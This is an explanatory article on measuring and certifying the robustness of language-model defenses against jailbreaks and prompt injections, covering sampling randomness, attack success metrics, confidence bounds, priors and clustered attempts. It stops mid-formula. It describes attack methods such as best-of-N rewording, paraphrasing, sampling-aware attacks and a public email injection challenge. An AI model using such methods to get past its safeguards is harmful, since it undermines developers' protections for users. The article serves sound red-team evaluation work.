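# Certifying AI defenses when attacks and models behave randomly

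## What is being claimed when a defense is called robust?

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, to refuse some requests, such as help with fraud. Attackers get around this training in two main ways. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions, hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, that makes the model act against its user. A defense is anything meant to stop such attacks, such as further training or a filter on the model's answers. Developers who call a defense robust usually point to a test in which attacks failed. These tests need careful reading because the same attack on the same model can fail on one run and succeed on the next.

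When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, gives a harmful answer about 2 times in 10,000, according to an estimate in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026). The question comes from a standard set of harmful requests. A tester who asks it 100 times has a 98% chance of seeing no harmful answers, while someone who asks 10,000 times should expect about two. Other models and requests showed the same pattern. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak added. When they took only the model's most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful one. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. An automatic classifier scored the answers, and even a rare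 classifier error, repeated over 10,000 answers, could account for part of the increase.

An attempt is one run of an attack against a model, ending in success or failure. A scenario is one test situation or attack goal, on which a tester may make several attempts. The judge is the person, program or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attempts, or of scenarios, that the judge counts as successful, and these two shares can differ widely. ASR@k is the share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts succeeds. The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is an ASR@10,000, while the 2 in 10,000 for Qwen2.5-7B is a rate over attempts within one scenario.

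### Where chance enters

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This drawing is called sampling. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the steps:

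P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The prompt's true success probability, p, is the sum of P(y | x) over every answer y that counts as harmful. For answers of ordinary length, there are too many possible answers to compute p exactly, so testers estimate it by sampling.

Raising a setting called temperature gives unlikely tokens a greater chance of being drawn. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, sampled answers to one fixed prompt and saw no harmful answers at temperature 0.7 and four at 1.0. But higher temperature does not always mean more harm. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. For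 Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests whose label changed between seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1.0, while full compliance was rarest at 1.0, perhaps because the answers became less coherent.

The 5.1% at temperature 0 is odd, since greedy decoding involves no random sampling. Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, traced the cause in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on traffic, changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny numerical difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of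 the text then diverges.

Horace He asked a large Qwen model to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens and first differed at the next one, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When he replaced the low-level routines with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate test with a smaller model.

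Whether this affects refusals depends on the model and the task. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) varied batch conditions for three very small models at temperature 0. Automatic scoring found changed safety labels in 0.51% of cases, but when Kadadekar read 63 candidate changes by hand, 17 were real, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. Rerunning 55 of the suspicious cases reproduced 22 changes with ordinary software and none with routines of the kind He describes. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports more variation. Between 12% and 58% of greedy answers repeated exactly from run to run, and verdicts changed on 1.0% to 4.3% of individual results, though these changes nearly cancelled out in the averages.

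An attack can make a model's answers to the same request vary more. *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026) reports an experiment in which models sorted texts by topic and received each request three times. Qwen3.8-Flash, at temperature 0, gave the same label all three times for 98 of 100 clean requests but only 89 of 100 that carried an injection. Another model, gpt-6-luna, did not vary. Variation from batching therefore matters little to an average over hundreds of requests, but a good deal to a claim about one request near the threshold for refusal.

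Attackers add randomness too, often on purpose. A best-of-N attack makes N attempts, usually with random changes to the request's wording or lettering, and needs only one to succeed. Ordinary users also vary their wording, without meaning to attack. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 innocent paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, and found that a paraphrase could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For Qwen2.5-7B, the question about xenophobic attitudes had a 0.0002 probability of getting a harmful answer, while one paraphrase of it had an estimated probability of 0.45.

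Finally, the judge can label identical answers differently. For 154 of the requests in Larsen's experiment, Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0 gave five answers that matched character for character. The judge, a language model running at its own default temperature, still assigned mixed labels to the five copies in 9 of those cases. For Llama 3.1 8B, this happened in 1 of 643 cases.

### Four claims under one word

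With so many moving parts, "robust" can mean at least four things.

The narrowest claim is that this exact prompt no longer works. It covers one string of text and one value of p, for a fixed model version, temperature, set of standing developer instructions and serving software. Supporting it requires many runs of that prompt under the conditions in which people will use the model. Larsen found that a single run of Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label over 20 runs 92.5% of the time, and recommends at least three runs per prompt. That is reasonable for a benchmark of typical behavior, but a security test must measure how often the model gives bad answers, even when most of its answers are safe. The xenophobia question in its original wording would pass three runs on Qwen2.5-7B with a probability of 0.9994. One run is enough only if decoding is greedy and the software is fully repeatable,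 and the result then applies only to that exact setup.

A broader claim is that this attack method no longer works. A method is a procedure for producing prompts, so the claim covers every prompt the procedure might produce for every goal of interest. A developer who replays last month's successful prompts and sees them fail has evidence only about those prompts. To test the method, the tester must use it to generate new prompts against the defended model and must state how many attempts the attacker gets. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports such a test of its training-based defense. A best-of-N attack with 7,200 attempts per request succeeded on 98% of requests against the original Llama2-7B and on 14% against the defended version. The defense helped a great deal against this attack with this many attempts, but the method still works on some requests.

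Many published figures support a third claim, that the average success rate over a set of attacks is low. Evidence for this claim must describe the set and what it represents. In AI 800-3, the US standards institute NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed list of benchmark questions from accuracy over the wider population of similar questions, and stresses that the two need different statistical methods. An attack success rate has the same ambiguity. A rate of 2% on 500 listed attacks may be exactly right for that list but a poor estimate of the rate on the next 500.

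An average can also hide which prompts are vulnerable. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) reports that when prompts that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had refused were slightly reworded, about 3.5% of the rewordings got full compliance. For most of the original prompts, every rewording had the same outcome, and no rewording of a request for executable malware got even partial compliance. The failures were concentrated in a minority of prompts, and an attacker who found one of those would succeed much more than 3.5% of the time.

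The strongest claim is that no attacker within a given budget can succeed with any strategy, including ones nobody has thought of. *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) treats an attack as a choice of how to divide a fixed amount of computing between improving the prompt and drawing more answers from the prompts already found. Most earlier attacks used nearly all of their computing to improve the prompt, then checked a single greedy answer. Moving some of the same computing to sampling raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points. The models had not changed, so the earlier tests had overstated their robustness by measuring attackers who divided their computing badly.

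Testing cannot prove the budget claim, because each attack tried sets only a lower bound on how well the best attacker can do, and a stronger attack may remain untried. Proving it requires a mathematical argument that covers all attacks of a defined kind. Without one, a developer can offer a record of determined attempts to break the defense by people who knew how it worked, which is useful evidence but does not settle the claim.

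### The quantity wanted and the number measured

A threat model is a statement of what counts as success, which goals the attacker has, and what access and budget. Security engineers have long used such statements. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the idea a form suited to systems that behave randomly. Their probabilistic threat model has three parts:

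- s, the true success criterion, which assigns 1 to an answer that really is the undesirable behavior and 0 to any other;
- 𝒟, a distribution of goals, which fixes which harmful requests matter and how much weight each one carries;
- C, the conditions, meaning the attacker's resources, knowledge and constraints.

The tester must also choose how to combine attempts into a result for each goal. For one attempt per goal, the quantity of interest is

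α = the probability that s(L(τ(P)); P) = 1, for a goal P drawn from 𝒟,

where τ is the attack's rewriting of the request and L(τ(P)) is the model's answer. Statisticians call such a target an estimand. What the tester computes is something else: the share of successes on n particular requests, as scored by a particular judge J. The attack success rate is an estimate of α, and it can miss for reasons that a larger sample does not cure.

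Some of the requests used to test a defense may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one of the 160 supposedly harmful requests in a published set asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Models answered between 31% and 52% of the set without any attack. Those rates reflect the choice of requests at least as much as the safety of the models.

The judge J may also differ from the criterion s. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times each. The ASR@100 was 100% under a judge that counts any answer without a known refusal phrase as a success, and 50% under a language model following written scoring rules. Some answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request, so at least part of the higher figure is an artifact of phrase matching.

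Two attack success rates can measure different quantities even when the requests and the judge are perfect. Chouldechova and colleagues reexamined a comparison in which one attack on a Llama 2 model scored 89% and another scored 31%. The first attack drew 392 answers per request and needed only one to succeed, while the second drew a single answer. A request that succeeds on only 1% of attempts has a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%, of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. Both scores may be correct, but they do not show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to judging a new drug by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival.

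### Two meanings of certification

Researchers use the word "certified" for two kinds of guarantee. The more common kind is statistical. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) defines a distribution of prompts, draws independent prompts from it, counts how often the model behaves as desired, and computes an interval that contains the true rate with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. It concludes, with 95% confidence, that Qwen-3 (4B) has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under one adversarial distribution of prompts. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) likewise bases its certificate for an attack filter on a confidence bound. Mathematicians have proved that, across many repeated tests, this procedure gives a wrong answer no more often than stated, but any one certificate may still be wrong. The guarantee also fails if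 the draws were not independent or if attackers send prompts from a different distribution.

The other kind is a proof about the model itself, so an unlucky sample can't make it wrong. Nazeri and colleagues obtain one by treating all possible answers to a fixed prompt as a tree that branches at every token. They search part of the tree for harmful answers and add up the exact probabilities of those they find. The unexplored part can only add to the total, so the sum is a proven lower bound on p, however poor the search, provided that the judge's labels are right. This bound can prove that a model is at least this dangerous, but not that it is safe. Certifying safety requires an upper bound, which must account for everything the search left out.

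Chaudhary and colleagues argue that proofs about a network's internal workings do not scale to modern models, and that statistical certificates are the strongest guarantees attainable for systems in real use. They also combine the two, using a verification program to obtain a guarantee for each sampled prompt and statistics to generalize across prompts. A statistical bound can be enough for a claim about one prompt, one method or one average, because the tester can sample from what the claim describes. But a claim about every attacker within a budget needs a proof, because an attacker who can choose the worst prompt does not draw from any distribution the tester has fixed. That proof covers only the attacks included in its definition.

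## How many failed attacks show that an attack no longer works?

Suppose an attack used to succeed once in 20 tries on average. The developer patches the model, and a tester runs the attack 20 more times without success. If the patch did nothing and the attempts are independent, the probability of 20 failures is still 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The tester needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success if the patch did nothing, because 0.95ⁿ first falls below 0.05 at n = 59.

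Fifty-nine failed attempts are enough only if the old success rate really was 5%. If that figure comes from one success in 20 attempts, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.13% to 25%. Adding 59 failures gives one success in 79 attempts. If the patch changed nothing, there would still be a 25% chance (20/79) that the one success fell among the first 20 attempts, so the record is weak evidence that the patch did anything. Estimates of the old rate also tend to be too high, because developers patch the attacks they have seen succeed, including some that succeeded by luck. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) describe a jailbreak prompt that worked on only 5 of 10 further attempts, although the method behind it had a published success rate of 80% against a newer model. It is safer to ignore the old rate and calculate which rates the new failures rule out.

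### The zero-success bound

If the true success rate is p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely such a clean record becomes. Setting the probability equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the record at that level:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A 95% upper confidence bound on an attack's success rate is a value computed from test results that lies above the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests. If every attempt fails, the bound is 13.9% after 20 attempts and just under 5% after 59.

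Taking logarithms of the equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Doctors know this as the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with the seminal discussion of why zero observed events do not mean zero risk. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to apply the rule whenever they read of an operation performed on more than 30 patients with no complications.

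Turning the formula around gives the number of failures a tester needs, with no successes, to support a given claim:

| Claim: true success rate is below | Failures needed, 95% confidence | Failures needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

Cutting the claimed attack success rate tenfold requires ten times as many attempts. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more.

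Common sets of test prompts are too small to support the claims in the table's lower rows. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviewed eight test sets and found that seven had the 299 prompts needed to claim a rate below 1%, but even the largest, with 2,100, had fewer than the 2,995 needed to claim a rate below 0.1%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% has a 73% chance of producing no harmful output on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, a widely used set, and a 59% chance on the 520 prompts of AdvBench. If a model produces no harmful output on AdvBench, its developer can report an upper bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174, without further testing.

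### When a few attempts succeed

One success does not make a test useless, but it raises the bound. The Clopper-Pearson method, which dates from 1934, extends the same reasoning to any count. For x successes in n attempts, the upper bound is the rate p at which the chance of seeing x or fewer successes is exactly 5%. With x = 0 this is the formula above. With x = 1 the equation becomes

(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

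and a claim of "below 1%" needs 473 attempts instead of 299. If a tester has 299 failures and the next attempt succeeds, the bound jumps from 1.0% to about 1.6%. Nazeri and colleagues count such abrupt changes among the method's drawbacks, along with a lower bound that stays at zero until a harmful answer appears.

A two-sided 95% interval leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its upper end after n failures is about 3.7/n. A security claim usually concerns only the upper end, so the one-sided bound of 3/n is the right one. Reports should state which bound they use, since the two-sided one is almost a quarter higher.

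The textbook alternative is the normal interval, p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate. After 100 failures, p̂ is 0 and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which would mean the attack can never succeed. After one success in 100, it runs from −0.95% to 2.95%, while the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.03% to 5.4%. The normal interval is based on the central limit theorem (CLT) and assumes that observed rates scatter symmetrically around the true rate, but when the true rate is near zero, they can fall much further above it than below it. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this interval for fewer than a few hundred data points and recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one.

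Wilson's interval, from 1927, contains every rate p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, using the standard error that p itself implies. The interval therefore has a nonzero width even when every attempt fails. After n failures and no successes, its upper end is 3.84/(n + 3.84), or 3.7% for 100 attempts. In simulations on pass-or-fail data, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that 95% Wilson intervals contained the true rate 95.3% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, a popular method that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed data, contained it 82.5% of the time overall and 69% of the time with 15 data points. When every attempt fails, every resample also contains only failures, so the bootstrap interval has zero width.

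Wilson's method is accurate on average over many situations, but its error rate can exceed the stated level in a particular one. After 100 failures, its one-sided 95% upper bound on the attack's success rate is 2.6%, while the exact bound is 2.95%. If the true rate were 2.7%, 100 attempts would all fail 6.5% of the time, so the tester would wrongly clear the model more often than the stated 5%. Clopper-Pearson keeps the error at or below 5% at every true rate, which makes it the safer choice for claiming that an attack no longer works.

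### What prior belief adds

The probability that the true rate lies below a 95% bound depends on what the tester believed before the test, called a prior, so it need not be 95%. Suppose the patch either removed the attack entirely or did nothing, and the tester initially considers both equally likely. If the patch did nothing, the chance of seeing 20 failures in 20 attempts is 0.36. After those failures, by Bayes' rule, the chance that the patch did nothing is 0.36/(0.36 + 1), or 26%. For a tester who was already 90% sure that the patch had removed the attack, it is 4%.

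For a rate that could take any value, statisticians usually choose a Beta(a, b) prior, which behaves roughly like a memory of a earlier successes and b earlier failures. After s successes in n attempts, the updated belief is Beta(a + s, b + n − s), and its 95th percentile serves as the Bayesian upper bound. Three priors give quite different results after 100 failures:

| Prior | Meaning | 95% upper bound | Expected successes in the next 1,000 attempts |
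|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | all rates equally likely | 2.9% | 10 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), the Jeffreys prior | more weight near 0 and 1 | 1.9% | 5 |
| Beta(5, 95) | 5 successes in 100 before the patch still count | 4.5% | 25 |

One of the first two priors predicts twice as many successes as the other, although textbooks present both as neutral. With a few dozen successes in the data, this gap would almost vanish. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) concludes that testers should put what they know into the prior, because noninformative priors can disagree when no event has occurred. It also warns against using a cautious upper bound in later calculations. In this example, treating 2.95% as the rate would predict about 30 successes in the next 1,000 attempts, three times the uniform prior's forecast.

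Assessors rarely know enough to specify a full prior distribution. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) ask only for the assessor's prior confidence θ that the failure rate meets an engineering goal ε. They then use the prior consistent with that confidence that gives the most pessimistic conclusion about the system. With no failures observed, that prior puts probability θ on a failure rate of exactly ε and the rest just above p, the rate the assessor wants to rule out. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, the classical bound requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million, while one who is only 10% sure needs 476 million.

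The same formula applies to attacks. The classical bound requires 299 failed attempts to support a claim that an attack now succeeds less than 1% of the time. A tester who is already 90% sure that a patch has cut the rate to 0.01% or less needs only 76, while one who is 10% sure needs 517. The lower number is justified only if evidence supports the 90%, such as a record of similar patches that held up. However many attempts fail, this method cannot support a claim that the rate is below ε, here 0.01%, because the tester has stated no belief about rates below that point.

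### Looking early and testing many attacks

The sample sizes above assume that the tester fixes the number of attempts in advance. In practice, people look at results as they arrive and decide whether to continue. Suppose a tester plans 299 attempts, sees one success, and extends the test to 473 attempts, where one success is still acceptable. If the true success rate is exactly 1%, the original plan wrongly clears the model 5% of the time, but the extended plan does so 7.6% of the time. Four more extensions of the same kind raise the error to about 13%. Stopping at the first success and concluding that the attack still works doesn't raise this error, because the model gets no second chance to pass.

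Testing many attacks also raises the chance of a false certification. If 20 attacks each still work 1% of the time and a tester runs each one 299 times, there is a 64% chance that at least one fails every time and is wrongly certified as no longer working. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error rate by 20, which keeps the chance of any false certification at or below 5% but requires 597 attempts per attack. The correction matters most when a developer tries many patches and reports only the one with the fewest successful attacks.

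A confidence sequence repairs the problem of early looks. It is a series of intervals, one after each attempt, that all contain the true rate together with probability 95%, so the tester may stop whenever they like. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one to decide when enough sampled answers have shown that a model's error rate is above or below a limit. After n answers, the interval extends on each side of the observed rate by

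rₙ = √( ln(2 × log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n) )

where δ is the permitted error, such as 0.05. The doubled logarithm pays for the repeated looks and grows very slowly. But this formula allows for the largest variance a yes-or-no outcome can have, which is far too pessimistic near zero. With no successes at all, it needs about 32,300 attempts to bring the upper end down to 1%.

A method built for rare events does much better. To test whether an attack's success rate is below 1%, the tester keeps two scores, each starting at 0.5. After a failed attempt, the tester multiplies the first score by 1/0.99 and the second by 0.998/0.99. After a success, the first score drops to 0 and the tester multiplies the second by 0.2. Each factor is the probability of the outcome if the rate is 0 (for the first score) or 0.2% (for the second), divided by its probability if the rate is 1%. If the true rate is 1% or more,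 neither score grows on average, and by a theorem of the mathematician Jean Ville, the chance that their sum ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check after every attempt and conclude that the rate is below 1% once the sum reaches 20. This takes 326 attempts with no success or 660 with one, compared with 299 and 473 when the number of attempts is fixed in advance.

### Telling two low rates apart

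Showing that one defense beats another takes far more data than bounding either of them. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each defense needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

attempts. That is about 430 each to tell 10% from 5%, about 2,300 to tell 2% from 1%, and about 23,500 to tell 0.2% from 0.1%. The last figure is nearly eight times the number of clean attempts that would bound a single rate at 0.1%.

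In *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how models adapt to a user's state, human raters found safety failures in 6 of 72 answers given under an added policy and in 1 of 72 from the plain model. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to +15.7 percentage points. If the policy had no effect, a gap this large would arise about 12% of the time, and correcting for the other comparisons in the study raises that figure to 58%. *PresenceBench* therefore reports the sixfold difference as a lead to follow up. If the true rates were the same as the observed ones, a test with about 150 answers per group would have had an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

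### The challenge with 6,000 failed attempts

In February 2026 the programmer Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI assistant named Fiu an email address and invited the public to make it leak a secret file. Fiu ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with about 15 lines of security instructions. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders in three days and no leak. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) gives a total of about 6,000 attempts by 2,000 people by June, still with no leak.

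Zero successes in 6,000 attempts give a 95% upper bound of 0.05%, or about one in 2,000. This bound assumes that every email was a full and independent attempt with the same chance of success, but Irarrázaval's account shows that this was not the case. After a few hundred attacks, Fiu began skipping emails as probable injections, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. If Fiu had properly read only 1,000 of the emails, the bound would be 0.3%. Around the 500th email, Fiu also noted in its memory that the volume of emails suggested a coordinated security exercise. An ordinary assistant that receives one malicious message among invoices and invitations has no such warning, so it may be more likely to fail.

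The attempts were not independent either. One person sent 20 variations within four minutes, and if one version of an idea fails, the others probably will too. Counting people instead of emails gives 2,000 trials and a bound of 0.15%. The rate also describes only the emails these people sent. Most were single attempts with no reply from Fiu to learn from, and Irarrázaval considers a patient attacker who has 20 exchanges with the assistant more dangerous than one who sends 20 variations at once. Willison, who found the result surprising, still advises against using such an assistant where an injection could do irreversible damage. The challenge is good evidence that casual email attacks rarely work on this model with these instructions, but it doesn't measure how often a skilled attacker who adapts would succeed.

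### Limits from software reliability

Even if all the assumptions held, 6,000 failures would imply only about a 50% chance that the next 6,000 attempts also fail. This estimate uses a uniform prior on the attack's success rate, which makes the chance of m more failures after n failures (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the same result for software failures. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another t₀ hours. Some aircraft systems must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. Showing this observer even a 50% chance of surviving that long would take 10⁹ hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. A shorter test is enough only for an observer who was already nearly convinced that the system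 is that reliable.

Finding and fixing faults improves reliability more slowly as testing continues. In one military control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the estimated time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364. The faults that cause failures most often show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. Patching jailbreaks one at a time probably has diminishing returns too, because testers first find the prompts that succeed most often.

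Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test a system with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight. Waiting for a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly in a test. If a system gets one input a month and a tester can run each in a tenth of a second, the test would take 16 days instead of more than a million years.

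Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object to the whole approach because its calculations treat each run as a coin toss with a fixed probability. A program may run perfectly 65,535 times and then fail when a counter overflows. Another may work for 35,040 hours and fail on 29 February. Malicious code may activate only on a trigger that no tester thinks of. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that these examples violate the conditions for using the coin-toss model and so do not refute it. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, add that the conditions are plausible for some real systems. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency was allowed to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000, and engineers eventually demonstrated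 this by statistical testing.

Both sides are partly right about language models. The coin-toss model fits them better than it fits most programs when a tester samples answers to one fixed prompt from an unchanged language model, in a fresh conversation each time. The coin-toss model fits an assistant with a memory, like Fiu, much worse. A hidden trigger would defeat random testing in either case. A model update also invalidates the old bound unless the developer can justify carrying the evidence over. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes extensions of Zhao and colleagues' method that justify carrying evidence over when vehicles change, and others that widen deployment in stages as clean evidence accumulates.

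*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) says that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can afford, and that faster computers had already moved it. Language models are easy to run many times in parallel. Fiu's 6,000 attempts cost about $500, and at that price the three million attempts needed to support a claim of one in a million would cost about $250,000, which a large developer could afford. But Littlewood and Strigini also noted that, as testing gets cheaper, doubts about the test equipment and the checking of results matter more than the number of runs. At a true rate of one in a million, three million attempts would produce about three real successes, while a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would add about 300 false ones.

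## What if the attempts are not independent?

A tester with a budget of 1,000 attempts could run one attack 1,000 times or run 1,000 different attacks once each. The first test gives far less information about attacks in general. Bounds such as 3/n for n failed attacks assume that each attempt is a new, independent draw from the situations the claim covers. Most security tests fall between these extremes, with several attempts on each of a few dozen or a few hundred scenarios. Attempts on the same scenario tend to end the same way.

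### Why attempts come in clusters

The most common reason attempts are not independent is that they share a scenario. An injected instruction that fits naturally into the user's task may fool an agent on nearly every attempt, while one that looks out of place may never work. In either case, ten attempts provide little more information than the first.

Attempts can also share an attack template, a basic idea that the attacker words in different ways. The 20 emails that one person sent to the assistant Fiu within four minutes are probably an example. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) treats each prompt template as a group and estimates from a small number of runs how much performance varies between templates. When an attack changes in response to the model's replies, its steps depend on one another even more closely, so *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, counts the whole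 sequence as one trial.

Other links come from the software. If the software is fully repeatable, reusing a random seed with the same prompt produces a copy of the earlier answer and adds no information. All the attempts in a test usually run on one snapshot, a saved version of the model from a particular point in training. A weakness in that snapshot affects every attempt, and running more attempts on it cannot show whether the next snapshot has the same weakness. Some products have a fallback model, an older model that takes over when a filter flags a request as risky. Similar requests tend to trigger the same filter, so they reach the same fallback model, with the same weaknesses.

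Whether attempts count as independent depends on the claim. If a tester samples 100 answers to one prompt in fresh conversations, the answers are independent draws for estimating that prompt's success probability, but they form a single cluster for a claim about all prompts of that kind.

### Intraclass correlation and effective sample size

Let pᵢ be the probability that an attempt succeeds in scenario i, and let μ be the average of these probabilities over all scenarios. The intraclass correlation is

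r = variance of pᵢ between scenarios / [μ(1 − μ)]

The denominator is the total variance of a yes-or-no outcome with average μ. r is also the ordinary correlation between two attempts on the same randomly chosen scenario. When the average success rate is 10%, r is 0 if every scenario has that same rate. It is 1 if attempts always succeed in a tenth of scenarios and never in the rest. It is 0.44 if attempts succeed half the time in a fifth of scenarios and never in the rest.

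Correlation makes an average less precise. The variance of the number of successes in m attempts on one scenario is the sum of m individual variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each r times as large as a variance. The total is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be for independent attempts. This multiplier is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the survey statistician Leslie Kish's work of 1965. Dividing the total number of attempts N by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent attempts that would carry as much information:

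effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

The attempts on one scenario are equivalent to at most 1/r independent ones, however large m is. At r = 0.5, ten attempts are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to just under 2.

Correlations this high are common when models repeat a task. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran AI agents on two sets of questions, usually 64 times per question, and found values of r from 0.30 to 0.77. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven models judge each answer in a set as correct or incorrect, ten times per answer. On the main question set, r ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so the ten judgments gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Neither experiment involved attacks. Mustahsan and colleagues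 treat a high r as a sign of reliability, because the agent behaves consistently on each task. For a security tester, it also means that repeating a scenario adds little information about other scenarios.

### The browser test of Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, contains enough data to estimate r for real attacks. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 as a browser agent in 110 scenarios, each with a prompt injection in the material the agent would read. The attacks came from earlier tests against another model, Claude Opus 4.7. The attacker made ten attempts per scenario, and a program checked whether each injection had worked. Without safeguards against prompt injection, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded (2.64%), all of them in 10 of the scenarios.

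If the attempts were independent and each had a 2.64% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.9736¹⁰, or 23%. About 26 of the 110 scenarios should then have had at least one success. The chance of 10 or fewer such scenarios would be below one in 10,000.

A beta-binomial model allows for the clustering. It gives each scenario its own success probability, drawn from a Beta(a, b) distribution, and treats attempts within the scenario as independent once that probability is fixed. The intraclass correlation is then 1/(a + b + 1), and the probability that all ten attempts on a scenario fail is

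[b/(a + b)] × [(b + 1)/(a + b + 1)] × … × [(b + 9)/(a + b + 9)]

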